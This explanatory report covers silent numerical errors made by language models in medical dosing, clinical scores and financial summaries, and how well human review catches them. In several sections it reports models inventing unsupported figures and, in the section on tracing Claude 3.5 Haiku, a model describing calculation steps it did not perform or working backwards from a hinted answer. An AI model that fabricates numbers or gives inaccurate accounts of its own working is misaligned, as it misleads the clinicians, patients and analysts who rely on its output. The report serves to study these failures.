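# Silent Numerical Errors in Language Models Used for Healthcare and Financial Decisions, and Whether Human Review Catches Them

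## What is a silent numerical error, and why does it matter in medicine and finance?

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained to predict text. Doctors, pharmacists, accountants and analysts now use them to work out numbers such as drug doses, risk scores, ledger balances and valuations. Unless a language model calls a calculator or runs code, it writes a number the same way it writes a word, by predicting what should come next, and the number can be wrong but look ordinary.

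In radiotherapy, a treatment machine measures out its beam in monitor units, and a medical physicist calculates how many will deliver the prescribed dose. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on such calculations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a required correction in 19 of 20 calculations for treatments centred on the point the machine rotates around, and in 14 of 20 at high reasoning effort. In these problems, the machine is calibrated for a point slightly farther from the radiation source than the point under treatment. Radiation weakens with the square of distance, so each unit delivers more dose than the calibration figure implies, by a factor of ((100 + d)/100)², where d is the depth in centimetres at which the beam's dose peaks. For d = 1.5, the factor is 1.03. In the case Nusrat works through, leaving out the correction raises the machine setting by 3.0%, against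 a tolerance of 1%, but the answer still has the right unit and a believable size.

For finance, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal for checking figures before display, gives a hypothetical example in which a model reports the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. An analyst might use the wrong figure as the growth rate in the textbook formula for valuing an endless stream of payments, value = next payment ÷ (discount rate − growth rate). At a discount rate of 10%, the denominator would fall from 4.3% to 4.0%, making the valuation 7.5% too high.

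Both are silent numerical errors, which are wrong numbers that look plausible, are well formatted and come with no warning. Other failures are easy to notice. A model may refuse to answer, a broken spreadsheet formula may return an error code instead of a total, or a chart may give a patient's age as 430. Any of these stops the work until somebody deals with it, but work continues after a silent error because nothing on the page shows that the number is wrong.

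The text around a wrong number gives the reader little help in spotting it. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote that a language model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. They argued that people tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge and often admit that they don't know, while a model can make mistakes almost anywhere. They were writing about the models of early 2025, and the radiotherapy result fits only half of their description. Sonnet 5.5 gave no warning, but it dropped the same step nearly every time. A regular error like that is easy to check for once someone has found it, but until then it affects nearly every case of its type.

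Whether a number counts as wrong depends on the tolerance. Nusrat accepts an answer within a set percentage of the reference value, from 0.5% for beam calibration to 2% for some other tasks. Solatorio suggests requiring an exact match for drug doses and rounding to one decimal place for economic growth. Under a looser rule that rounds to whole percentages, "6%" is a correct report of 5.7%, but it becomes an error when someone uses it as 6.0 in a calculation.

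### Where a wrong number enters

The same wrong figure can have several origins, and the origin largely decides which safeguard has a chance of stopping it.

- The model misreads its source. Solatorio cites an experiment in which researchers supplied a text with an altered drug dose and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different one.
- It recalls a wrong fact or formula. A model might write out the Cockcroft–Gault formula for kidney function without the factor of 0.85 that applies to women, which makes the result 18% too high.
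- It chooses the wrong method, for instance multiplying a quarterly return of 2% by four to get 8% a year when the contract calls for compounding, which gives 8.24%.
- It slips in the arithmetic, so that invoices adding up to 48,130 appear as 48,310.
- It confuses units or scale. The four best models in Nusrat's tests scored between 99.3% and 100% on calculation, and three of their few errors were tenfold decimal slips in a calibration dose.
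- It fabricates a figure, supplying a number that neither its input nor any calculation supports. An empty cell for last year's rent acquires an amount that resembles its neighbours.
- It gives a biased judgement as a number, one that shifts with something that should not affect it. A borrower's risk rating worsens when only the ethnicity on the application changes.

Researchers who build medical calculation tests use similar but shorter lists. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) divides errors into knowledge, extraction from the patient's record, calculation, and other errors, including unit conversion. Before special training, and without worked examples in the prompt, most failures were due to knowledge errors rather than arithmetic. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a safety filter for medical models, adds cases where an input is missing or contradicts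 another. In those cases, the model should explain why it can't give a number, and any confident figure is a fabrication. Neither list includes biased judgements, presumably because a formula has one correct answer, while a risk rating often has none to compare it with.

A calculator removes only some of these errors. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained three small models to write a short program for each medical calculation and let software run it. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. But the model still picks the formula and copies the inputs from the patient's notes, so if it copies the wrong blood result, the program will run the calculation correctly on the wrong value.

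A citation does not guarantee that a number is reliable. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an older case in which a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older machine that sends current one way through the patient. The model cited a source that covered only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and use less of it. The source therefore did not support the recommended dose, whether or not the dose was correct, and a reader would have had to open the source to find out.

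### Where models supply numbers today

AI use is better documented in medicine than in finance. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Thirty per cent used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to document billing codes, charts or visits. These writing tasks also involve numbers, since a discharge note includes doses, intervals and test results. England's National Health Service uses 27 AI note-taking tools. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found such tools had mistranscribed drugs and diagnoses. A wrong drug name can make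 the dose wrong even when the number is transcribed correctly.

Clinicians also ask for numbers directly. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for medical professionals, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinicians in that study sent it 270 million queries, 51.9% of which concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management. It is unclear how many queries asked for a dose, but a guide from the UMass Medical School Library lists dosing among the tool's uses. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that pharmacists at the university tested the tool's medication advice and found a dangerously high dose for a heart drug. Clinicians also ask for clinical scores, which turn a patient's measurements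 into an estimate of organ function or the chance of survival. The calculation tests above mainly cover these scores.

In finance, models sort transactions for bookkeepers, write spreadsheet formulas, pull figures out of company filings, summarise credit applications and answer household questions about mortgages and pensions. The 2026 surveys provide more information about errors than about how many people use models for each task. *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (Macabacus, 2026) gives its main result in its title. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) turns that result into a claim about firms, which does not follow, because many respondents may work for the same few employers or have the same incident in mind. Macabacus also sells products to these firms. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting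 AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives a lower figure, but for errors in financial reporting that reached outside audiences. An "AI-generated error" can be a misspelt name or a misstated margin, so neither figure measures how often numbers are wrong. The surveys do establish that many people in the industry believe flawed output gets past the people meant to catch it.

Documented cases are harder to find than survey answers, partly because nobody files an incident report about a wrong number they haven't noticed. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) asserts that financial summarisation systems have produced material misstatements by miscopying figures from earnings reports, but gives no example.

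### Why a small error can change a decision

The 3% radiotherapy error gives the patient about 3% too much radiation, so the harm is in proportion to the error. Many other decisions depend on a cut-off, and for these the size of an error is a poor predictor of its consequences.

A small numerical error can change a decision when the true value is close to a cutoff. For example, a doctor may have to halve a drug's dose when kidney clearance falls below 30 millilitres a minute. If a patient's true clearance is 29 and the model reports 31, an error of 7%, the patient gets twice the intended dose. Similarly, a lender that refuses loans when repayments exceed 43% of income could wrongly approve an applicant whose true ratio is 43.5% if the model reports 42.5%. Much larger errors can leave the decision unchanged when the true value is far from the cutoff. If the kidney patient's true clearance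 were 90, a report of 70 would not change this drug's dose.

The effect of a small error depends on how many cases are close to a cutoff. Suppose a drug's dose changes at a clearance of 30, and among 1,000 patients about 20 fall in each one-unit step just below it. An error that adds two units to every result moves about 40 patients above the cutoff, and all 40 get the wrong dose. Accuracy scores can hide such errors, because a test with a 1% tolerance accepts 30.1 when the true value is 29.9, even though the two values call for different doses.

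The cut-off can also be wrong. In January 2026 Google removed its AI-generated summaries for searches about the normal range of liver blood tests, after The Guardian reported that they were misleading. According to Gizmodo, the summaries listed many numbers without accounting for a person's nationality, sex or ethnicity. If the two cut-offs that define a normal range are wrong, someone with an accurate laboratory result may conclude that they don't need a doctor.

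### What review leaves behind

The usual answer to all this is that a person will check. Human oversight means any arrangement in which a person can check, change or reject a model's output before or after it takes effect. Two rates describe how well it works. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. The same two rates apply to an automatic check. What gets through is the residual error rate, the share of all outputs that are still wrong after review:

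residual error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors finds 12 and misses 8, which leaves a residual error rate of 0.8%. At the same rates, a million outputs would leave 8,000 errors.

The formula assumes that the reviewer fixes every error found and never changes a correct output to a wrong one. False alarms make the second assumption less likely to hold. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer also flags 49 of the 980 correct outputs, so only 12 of 61 flags, about one in five, are real errors. If the reviewer then changes one in ten of those 49 to a wrong value, that adds about five new errors to the eight the reviewer missed. The rarer the errors, the larger the share of false alarms among the flags. Nusrat, who tested models as checkers of a colleague's work, estimates that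 where 1% of calculations are wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from several weaker models would be genuine when those models saw only the final result.

A single catch rate can also hide which kinds of errors reviewers miss. Suppose ten of the 20 wrong outputs are obvious, such as an impossible age, and ten are silent. A reviewer who finds all ten obvious errors and two of the silent ones catches 60% of errors overall but only 20% of the silent ones, and all eight missed errors are silent.

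A reviewer's catch rate can also change with how often errors appear. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and the reviewer, who now seldom sees a mistake, catches 20% of them instead of 60%. In 1,000 outputs, the number of errors falls from 20 to 5, and the number the reviewer misses falls from 8 to 4. If the reviewer still caught 60%, only 2 would be missed.

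## Why do language models produce wrong numbers that look right?

A language model has no built-in calculator. Software called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the system picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This process favours tokens that are likely in the context, so a wrong figure usually has the right unit and a sensible number of decimal places.

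### How a model writes a number

Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while OpenAI's recent open-weight models and newer Llama versions have a token for every number of up to three digits. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates the difference with the sum 347 + 231. With three-digit tokens, the model has to produce 578 in a single step, choosing from 1,000 options. With one token per digit, it writes 5, then 7, then 8, and each step can use the digits already written.

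Some tokenisers group the digits of longer numbers from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and 56789 becomes 567 and 89. The 4 and the 9 belong in the same column of a sum, but the 4 is a token by itself and the 9 shares a token with the 8. Experiments cited in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* found that accuracy improved when the tokeniser grouped digits from the right, as people do when they write 56,789, or made each digit a separate token.

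Even when a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the order is awkward for addition. People add from the right, carrying as they go, but a model writes from the left. In 347 + 258 = 605, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but the answer starts with 6 because 7 + 8 carries a one into the tens, which then carry a one into the hundreds. The model has to write the 6 before it writes the tens and ones digits.

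Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit sums to see how far they look ahead. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to try to read the second digit of the answer from a model's internal values before the model wrote it. When the models wrote the units first, so that they had no carry to anticipate, the probe succeeded about 10% of the time, as expected by chance. When the models wrote in the normal order, it succeeded 29% or 69% of the time, depending on how the tokeniser had split the question. These models had therefore learned some lookahead, although training scored them only on the next digit. The researchers argue that nothing in training forces this lookahead to be complete, and they leave open whether this explains errors in large commercial models.

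The same question can also get different answers, because many chat products draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If a model gives the digit 5 a probability of 80% and the digit 6 a probability of 20%, about two runs in ten will contain the 6, and the rest of each of those answers will build on it. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of the company's researchers and getting three different dates, all wrong. Developers can remove most of this variation by making the system always take the most probable token, but the answer will still be wrong if that token is wrong. The radiotherapy errors were consistent too, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that a number is right.

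### What happens inside a model when it adds

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59. The model used two pathways in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, while the other determined only the last digit, using a stored association between numbers ending in 6 and 9 and a sum ending in 5. Together, they gave 95.

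When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but learned to do it separately. Asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer. The working a model shows beside a figure is therefore poor evidence of how it produced the figure. However, the tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

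Work on other models also fits the idea that they process numbers in separate parts. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested whether a probe could recover facts about a number from a model's representation of it. In GPT-2 and a small Llama 3.2 model, the probe recovered the last digit almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 7 or 9. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier paper from Baeumel's group, found separate circuits for separate digit positions. If one circuit failed while the others worked, most of the digits would still be right, making the error especially hard to spot by eye.

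### Why longer numbers and longer calculations go wrong

Ni tested three model families from early 2026 on basic tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Without extended reasoning, all of them did much worse on numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range. GPT-5.4's share of exactly correct answers fell from 76.6% to 40.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 82.2% to 50.0%. GPT-5.4 still got 65.2% of the digits right on the longer numbers, so many of its wrong answers were partly correct.

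Longer numbers contain more digits to get wrong and more carries to pass along. Ni adds that small and round numbers are common in training text while long ones are rare, and that the usual scheme for tracking each token's position works poorly at distances that training did not cover. With decimals, a tokeniser may split 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and since 11 is larger than 9, a model may rank 9.11 above 9.9.

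The transformer design that underlies language models can learn to add accurately. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports on tiny models trained only on sums of 5 to 15 digits. Early versions failed on long chains of carrying and borrowing, so the researchers added more of those cases to the training data, and many of the resulting models exceeded 99.999% accuracy. A general-purpose model's training does far less to teach exact addition, because most of the text contains no long sums.

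Extra steps, like extra digits, make a wrong answer more likely. If each step of a calculation is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step calculation is right only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Later steps also build on any early error, so the final answer can be wrong even if every later step is done correctly.

### Why training favours a figure over "I don't know"

Models also supply figures they have no basis for, which arithmetic slips don't explain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to continue ordinary text, where the words "revenue was" are followed by an amount. Some continuations follow a learnable pattern, but others, such as a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary, and a model that hasn't learned the date can't tell it from a false one. The paper argues that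 errors on such facts follow from the statistics of learning, even without any special flaw in the model.

The second stage is testing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing therefore scores better on average than leaving a blank, even when the guess has only a 5% chance of being right. Developers who select and tune models for high scores end up with models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) makes a version of this argument.

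Deducting points for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 19, only above 95%. A wrong drug dose arguably deserves a penalty at least that high. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to change their scoring, because a separate test for hallucinations would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

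Developers often tune a model on human ratings of its answers, which adds to this effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. A dose followed by three sentences of doubt may score worse than the dose alone, even when the doubt is justified.

There is evidence that models contain some signal of the gaps in their knowledge. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a circuit that declined to answer by default, and that features for familiar names switched it off. Sometimes a familiar name switched off the circuit even though the model had learned nothing else about the person, and the model then made up an answer. The same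 error could plausibly occur when a model is asked for a well-known company's cash flow in an obscure quarter, though the researchers did not test figures of that kind.

The guessing argument best explains errors in recalled facts, such as a dose or last year's revenue. It explains less about a sum that goes wrong halfway, because the model is then uncertain about a single digit, and no benchmark lets it leave that digit blank.

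### How financial training made a model invent figures

Companies often adapt a general model to their field by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialised examples. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested how fine-tuning affects the numbers in financial summaries. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open-weight model, and made two variants. They trained the first on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing tasks. For the second, they added 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises.

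All three variants summarised the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real annual reports filed with the US securities regulator. Half of the texts contained amounts, such as revenue in dollars. The other half contained none, although some included percentages. Li and Liu sorted unsupported content into three levels by how hard it is to detect:

- Overt: an amount with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which software can find by searching for the marker.
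- Covert-explicit: an amount without a marker, such as "3.3 billion", which requires a comparison with the source.
- Covert-implicit: a claim about quantity without an amount, such as "maintained stable debt levels", which requires an understanding of the sentence.

| Share of summaries flagged | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.8% | 17.9% |
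| After financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| After questions and calculations too | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last overt rate, but the detailed count is 218 of 240, or 90.8%. The original model's figure should also be corrected to 6.25%, based on a count of 15 flagged summaries. In 14 of those 15, the automatic detector mistakenly flagged dollar amounts copied faithfully from the source. The original model's covert-implicit rate of 17.9% also came mostly from faithful paraphrase. The original model's summaries contained almost no invented content, so fine-tuning did more damage than the headline rates suggest.

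Two people checked a sample of the detector's results. Compared with the judgments they agreed on, the detector missed about 1% of overt fabrications but nearly half of the fabrications at each of the other two levels, so the overt column is the one to rely on.

Li and Liu call the main pattern template injection, meaning that the fine-tuned models inserted stock phrases and amounts regardless of the source. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of summaries from the model trained on financial writing, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of them. The model with calculation training put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. One source text reported a 142% rise in a company's data centre revenue but contained no dollar amounts. The model trained on financial writing summarised it with four claims that would look normal in an annual report: revenue of USD 1.3 billion,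 growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income.

The model trained on financial writing made things up, but it also presented information better. On a five-point automatic scale, its score for extracting key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9, while its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. Someone who tried it on key points first would have had good reason to trust it.

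Li and Liu explain the results by separating numerical competence, the ability to calculate correctly, from numerical discipline, the habit of leaving an amount out when the source doesn't support one. The original model got none of 50 financial calculations within 1% of the right answer, but it left amounts out when it should. A fourth variant, trained only on calculations, got 32% within 1%. Li and Liu take that improvement as proof that poor arithmetic did not cause the fabrications, but a score of 32% is weak support for that claim. The 120 texts without amounts are better evidence, because summarizing them required no calculation and the model trained on financial writing still invented currency amounts in 96.7% of them.

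The claim that numeracy training makes fabrication worse holds for only half of the data. After the extra training, the overt fabrication rate rose from 69.2% to 91.7% where the source contained amounts, but fell from 96.7% to 90.0% where it contained none. The training also mixed finance questions with calculations, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. To test whether the amount of training was responsible, Li and Liu trained another variant on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its overt rate was lower, at 64.6%, but on synthetic texts it tended to repeat one sentence until it reached its output limit, which left less room for fabrication.

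These rates come from one training recipe applied to a small model several generations old. A larger model might invent amounts less often after fine-tuning, or it might invent amounts that are more plausible for the company and harder to catch. The stock amounts depend on the training examples, and Li and Liu did not trace which examples produced them. Their test is easier to apply to other models than their percentages are. A firm that fine-tunes a model can give it texts with no amounts and count how many amounts it returns.

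### How reasoning and tools change the errors

Newer models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. A carry or a subtotal then becomes text that the next step can use, so the model doesn't have to produce the whole result at once. Ni compared Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The highest setting raised accuracy on the longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, but used about 21 times as many tokens per request. It lowered accuracy on numbers of normal length from 92.5% to 86.4%, so extra reasoning can also introduce mistakes. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, also found that leading models needed very long reasoning for basic calculations, and that splitting numbers into several tokens made this worse.

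Reasoning helped less with tasks that depend on reading. Gemini 3 improved only from 66.3% to 69.2% on questions about long lists of numbers, and it stayed at about 77% on arithmetic set within a passage of text. But it improved from 26.4% to 78.2% on school-style word problems, so the effect of reasoning does not cleanly separate reading errors from calculation errors. Tool use separates them more clearly, because once software does the arithmetic, wrong formulas and miscopied values make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

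*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, October 2025) shows an earlier stage of this shift. It tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculation problems and compared their answers with those of Omni Calculator, the online calculator company that ran the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Rounding mistakes made up 35% of the errors, calculation mistakes 33%, wrong methods 13%, wrong assumptions 12% and refusals less than 1%.

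The company has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly, and it accepted only answers that exactly matched the figure its calculator displayed. A body mass index of 31.8 was marked wrong when the calculator showed 31.9. Counting all rounding errors as correct would raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63% to about 74%. Other errors were small but real. For a $50,000 deposit earning 5% a year, compounded weekly for 18 months, three of the five chatbots gave a wrong balance, each within $17 of the correct $53,892.27.

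Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top scorer, had the largest share of method errors (18%) and of wrong assumptions (16%), as one would expect if other mistakes make up more of the total when arithmetic improves. But Grok 4 scored almost the same, and 39% of its errors were in rounding, so these five models alone don't establish a trend. The 2026 radiotherapy tests are stronger evidence, because the best models made almost no arithmetic errors while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept leaving out a necessary step.

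It can also be hard to tell a calculation error from a different assumption. One ORCA question concerned a 35-year-old with $40,000 saved who puts away $500 a month until age 67 at a 7% annual return. The calculator's answer was $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4's was $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attributed the difference to an error in calculating 40,000 × 1.07³², but that error accounts for only about $48 of the gap of more than $46,000. Grok's total is correct to the cent if each year's $6,000 goes in at the start of the year, and the calculator's is correct if it goes in at the end. The question didn't specify the timing, so a program that did the arithmetic perfectly would have returned either figure, depending on which timing the model had given it.

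## How often are the clinical numbers wrong, and what could the errors do to patients?

Weak kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so doctors estimate kidney function before they choose a dose. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates clearance, the volume of blood the kidneys clean each minute. It uses a patient's age, weight, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail:

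clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight (kg) ÷ (72 × creatinine (mg/dL)), × 0.85 for women

For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5, the first part of the formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 108 = 33, and the factor for women lowers it to 28. A model that omits the factor reports 33.

If she has a blood clot, that difference doubles her daily dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner. The US label sets a standard treatment dose of 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours and reduces it to once a day when clearance is below 30. She should get 60 mg a day based on the correct clearance of 28, but gets 120 mg if it is reported as 33. The main danger of too much enoxaparin is bleeding. A clearance of 33 is ordinary at her age, so the figure gives her doctor no reason to recalculate it.

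Estimates of how often models get such results wrong range from about 3% to 65%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what testers gave the models, such as the formula, a way to run code, or both.

### Clinical scores from memory

The best-known test of these calculations is MedCalc-Bench, released in 2024. Each question describes a patient and asks for the result of one of 55 medical calculators. For equations like Cockcroft–Gault, an answer within 5% of the reference counts as correct. For calculators that add up points, like the Glasgow Coma Scale for levels of consciousness, the answer must match exactly. The woman's 33 would be marked wrong because the accepted range around 28.3 ends at 29.8.

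Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, collected the published scores. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Question only | 34.8% |
| GPT-4 | One worked example in the prompt | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Long reasoning and Python | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extra training on the benchmark's practice questions | 74.0% |

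The scores come from different editions of the test, so they can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4, the oldest model in the table, beat two newer ones, probably because the worked example helped. A model can also reach the correct answer through faulty steps. When one group of researchers graded the steps as well as the final answer, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

The answer key also contained errors. In March 2026 Krohn-Grimberghe compared the code behind all 55 calculators with the original medical sources and found about 20 errors. Because of a typo, "liver_diease", one survival index gave no points for liver disease to any patient who had it. A mismatch between two names kept APACHE-II, an intensive care score, from counting chronic illness. The factor for converting fentanyl patches to an equivalent morphine dose was 0.13, but US guidance gives 2.4, about 18 times as much.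 Several of the errors had reached the reference answers, so a model's correct answer could be marked wrong. These were silent numerical errors in ordinary software, which repeats a mistake for every patient it applies to.

Krohn-Grimberghe also argued that the test should be open-book, since no doctor memorises APACHE-II. With each calculator's formula, inputs and scoring rules added to the prompt, GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered 81.5% of 1,100 questions correctly, up from 51.9%. GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. Both models could run Python, and GLM-4.6V may have done so even when it wasn't given the formulas, which would explain its higher starting score.

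Part of the improvement may come from identifying which formula the examiner intended, because several clinical scores have more than one valid version. For example, MELD 3.0, the latest version of a score that ranks patients for liver transplants, adds 1.33 points for women. A model that uses the older version gives a defensible answer that doesn't match the answer key.

To estimate how well a stronger model could do, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2-Thinking the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong when given the formula and step-by-step guidance. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them using search and tools. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of the remaining 58 failures to the model, 19 to the answer key or scoring, and 10 to ambiguous questions. If GPT-5.2 could also solve the 902 questions that GLM-4.6V got right, its accuracy would be between 94.7% and 97.4%. This range is optimistic because Krohn-Grimberghe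 did not test GPT-5.2 on those 902 questions and used GPT-5.2's own assessment of its failures when deciding which ones to attribute to the answer key.

By this analysis, missing formulas lower models' scores by about 30 percentage points, imprecise arithmetic by 5 to 13, and wrong values taken from the patient's notes by 3 to 5. Wrong values remain a problem even when a hospital connects the model to a tested calculator. For instance, models sometimes take a value from the wrong hospital visit. Suppose the 80-year-old's notes also contain a creatinine of 1.1 from last year, and the model uses it. The complete formula, including the factor for women, would then give a clearance of 39, and she would get the double dose even though the calculation itself was correct.

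The score of 34.8% is a good reason not to ask a chatbot for a clinical score from memory, but it is a poor guide to the accuracy of products that supply the formula or run the calculation in software. It also doesn't measure how many errors would change a patient's treatment, because a result that is 6% too high counts the same as one that is 600% too high.

### When the model has to choose the calculator

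Doctors rarely ask for a formula by name. They may instead ask how worried to be about a patient with chest pain, and answering that can take several scores in sequence. NEWS2 checks whether the patient is stable, the HEART Pathway sorts patients by risk, and GRACE estimates the chance of death. If the patient needs an X-ray of the heart's arteries, the Mehran score estimates the risk from the procedure.

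*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks of this type. Each request was vague, and the patient's details were in a database of hospital records that the model had to query. The model could also search the web and run Python. The researchers separately scored each model's choice of calculators, the data it retrieved and the accuracy of its results.

Even the leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had trouble picking all the calculators a task required. They also did poorly when they had to query the database several times, and they often worked out the numbers themselves instead of using Python. A missed calculator may be the hardest of these problems for a doctor to notice, because there is no figure to check.

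The design has two limitations. Numerical accuracy is measured only on the calculators a model used, so a model that skips the difficult ones can still score well. GPT-5, one of the models tested, also drafted the calculator sequences used as the answer key. People reviewed and adjusted them, but the key may still favour GPT-5's approach to a case.

People find the choice of calculator difficult too. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,009 multiple-choice questions about which of 35 calculators suited a case. On a subset of 100, the best model, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly 66.0% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and two people are too few to represent doctors in general. About half of the best models' errors came from misunderstanding the question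 or the case, and only 7% came from gaps in their knowledge of the calculators.

### Doses for children

Unlike a score, which informs a decision, a dose can go straight into a prescription. Models did best at dosing when the question contained all the information they needed. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025), 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards answered nine questions between June and August 2024, and three models answered the same ones. In one question, a child weighing 10 kg needs 10 mg per kilogram of the painkiller dipyrone, from a 50 mL bottle containing 1.25 g per 5 mL. The dose is 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 mL, regardless of the bottle's size.

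The nurses got 93.1% of the answers right, but about one in six got the hardest question wrong. ChatGPT-4o got all nine questions right, as did a Claude model that the paper calls 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, failed three.

As a rough human baseline, experienced staff who knew they were in a study got about 7% of routine sums wrong. That rate is for a single unaided calculation. On a ward, a colleague may repeat the sum, but nurses also have to deal with interruptions. Levin and colleagues also compared response times, but the nurses' average of 27 minutes has a standard deviation of more than two hours, so some of them presumably left the online form open.

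### Doses that depend on a rule the model must know

In the same summer, another OpenAI model did very badly on a different dosing task. Local anaesthetics numb part of the body by blocking nerves, but too much in the bloodstream can cause seizures, loss of consciousness and heart failure. In June 2024, Suppan, Fubini and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini 1.0 for the maximum safe dose of local anaesthetic in ten invented cases, once per case (*Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2025).

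The reference rules use the patient's actual weight or an ideal weight based on height, whichever is lower, up to a maximum of 70 kg. They then cut the dose by 20% for one risk factor, such as pregnancy or being 70 or older, and by 30% for two or more. If a drug has a limit of 3 mg per kilogram and a 75-year-old with no other risk factors weighs 90 kg and has an ideal weight of 72 kg, the full rules allow 70 × 3 × 0.8 = 168 mg. Multiplying the actual weight by the limit gives 270 mg.

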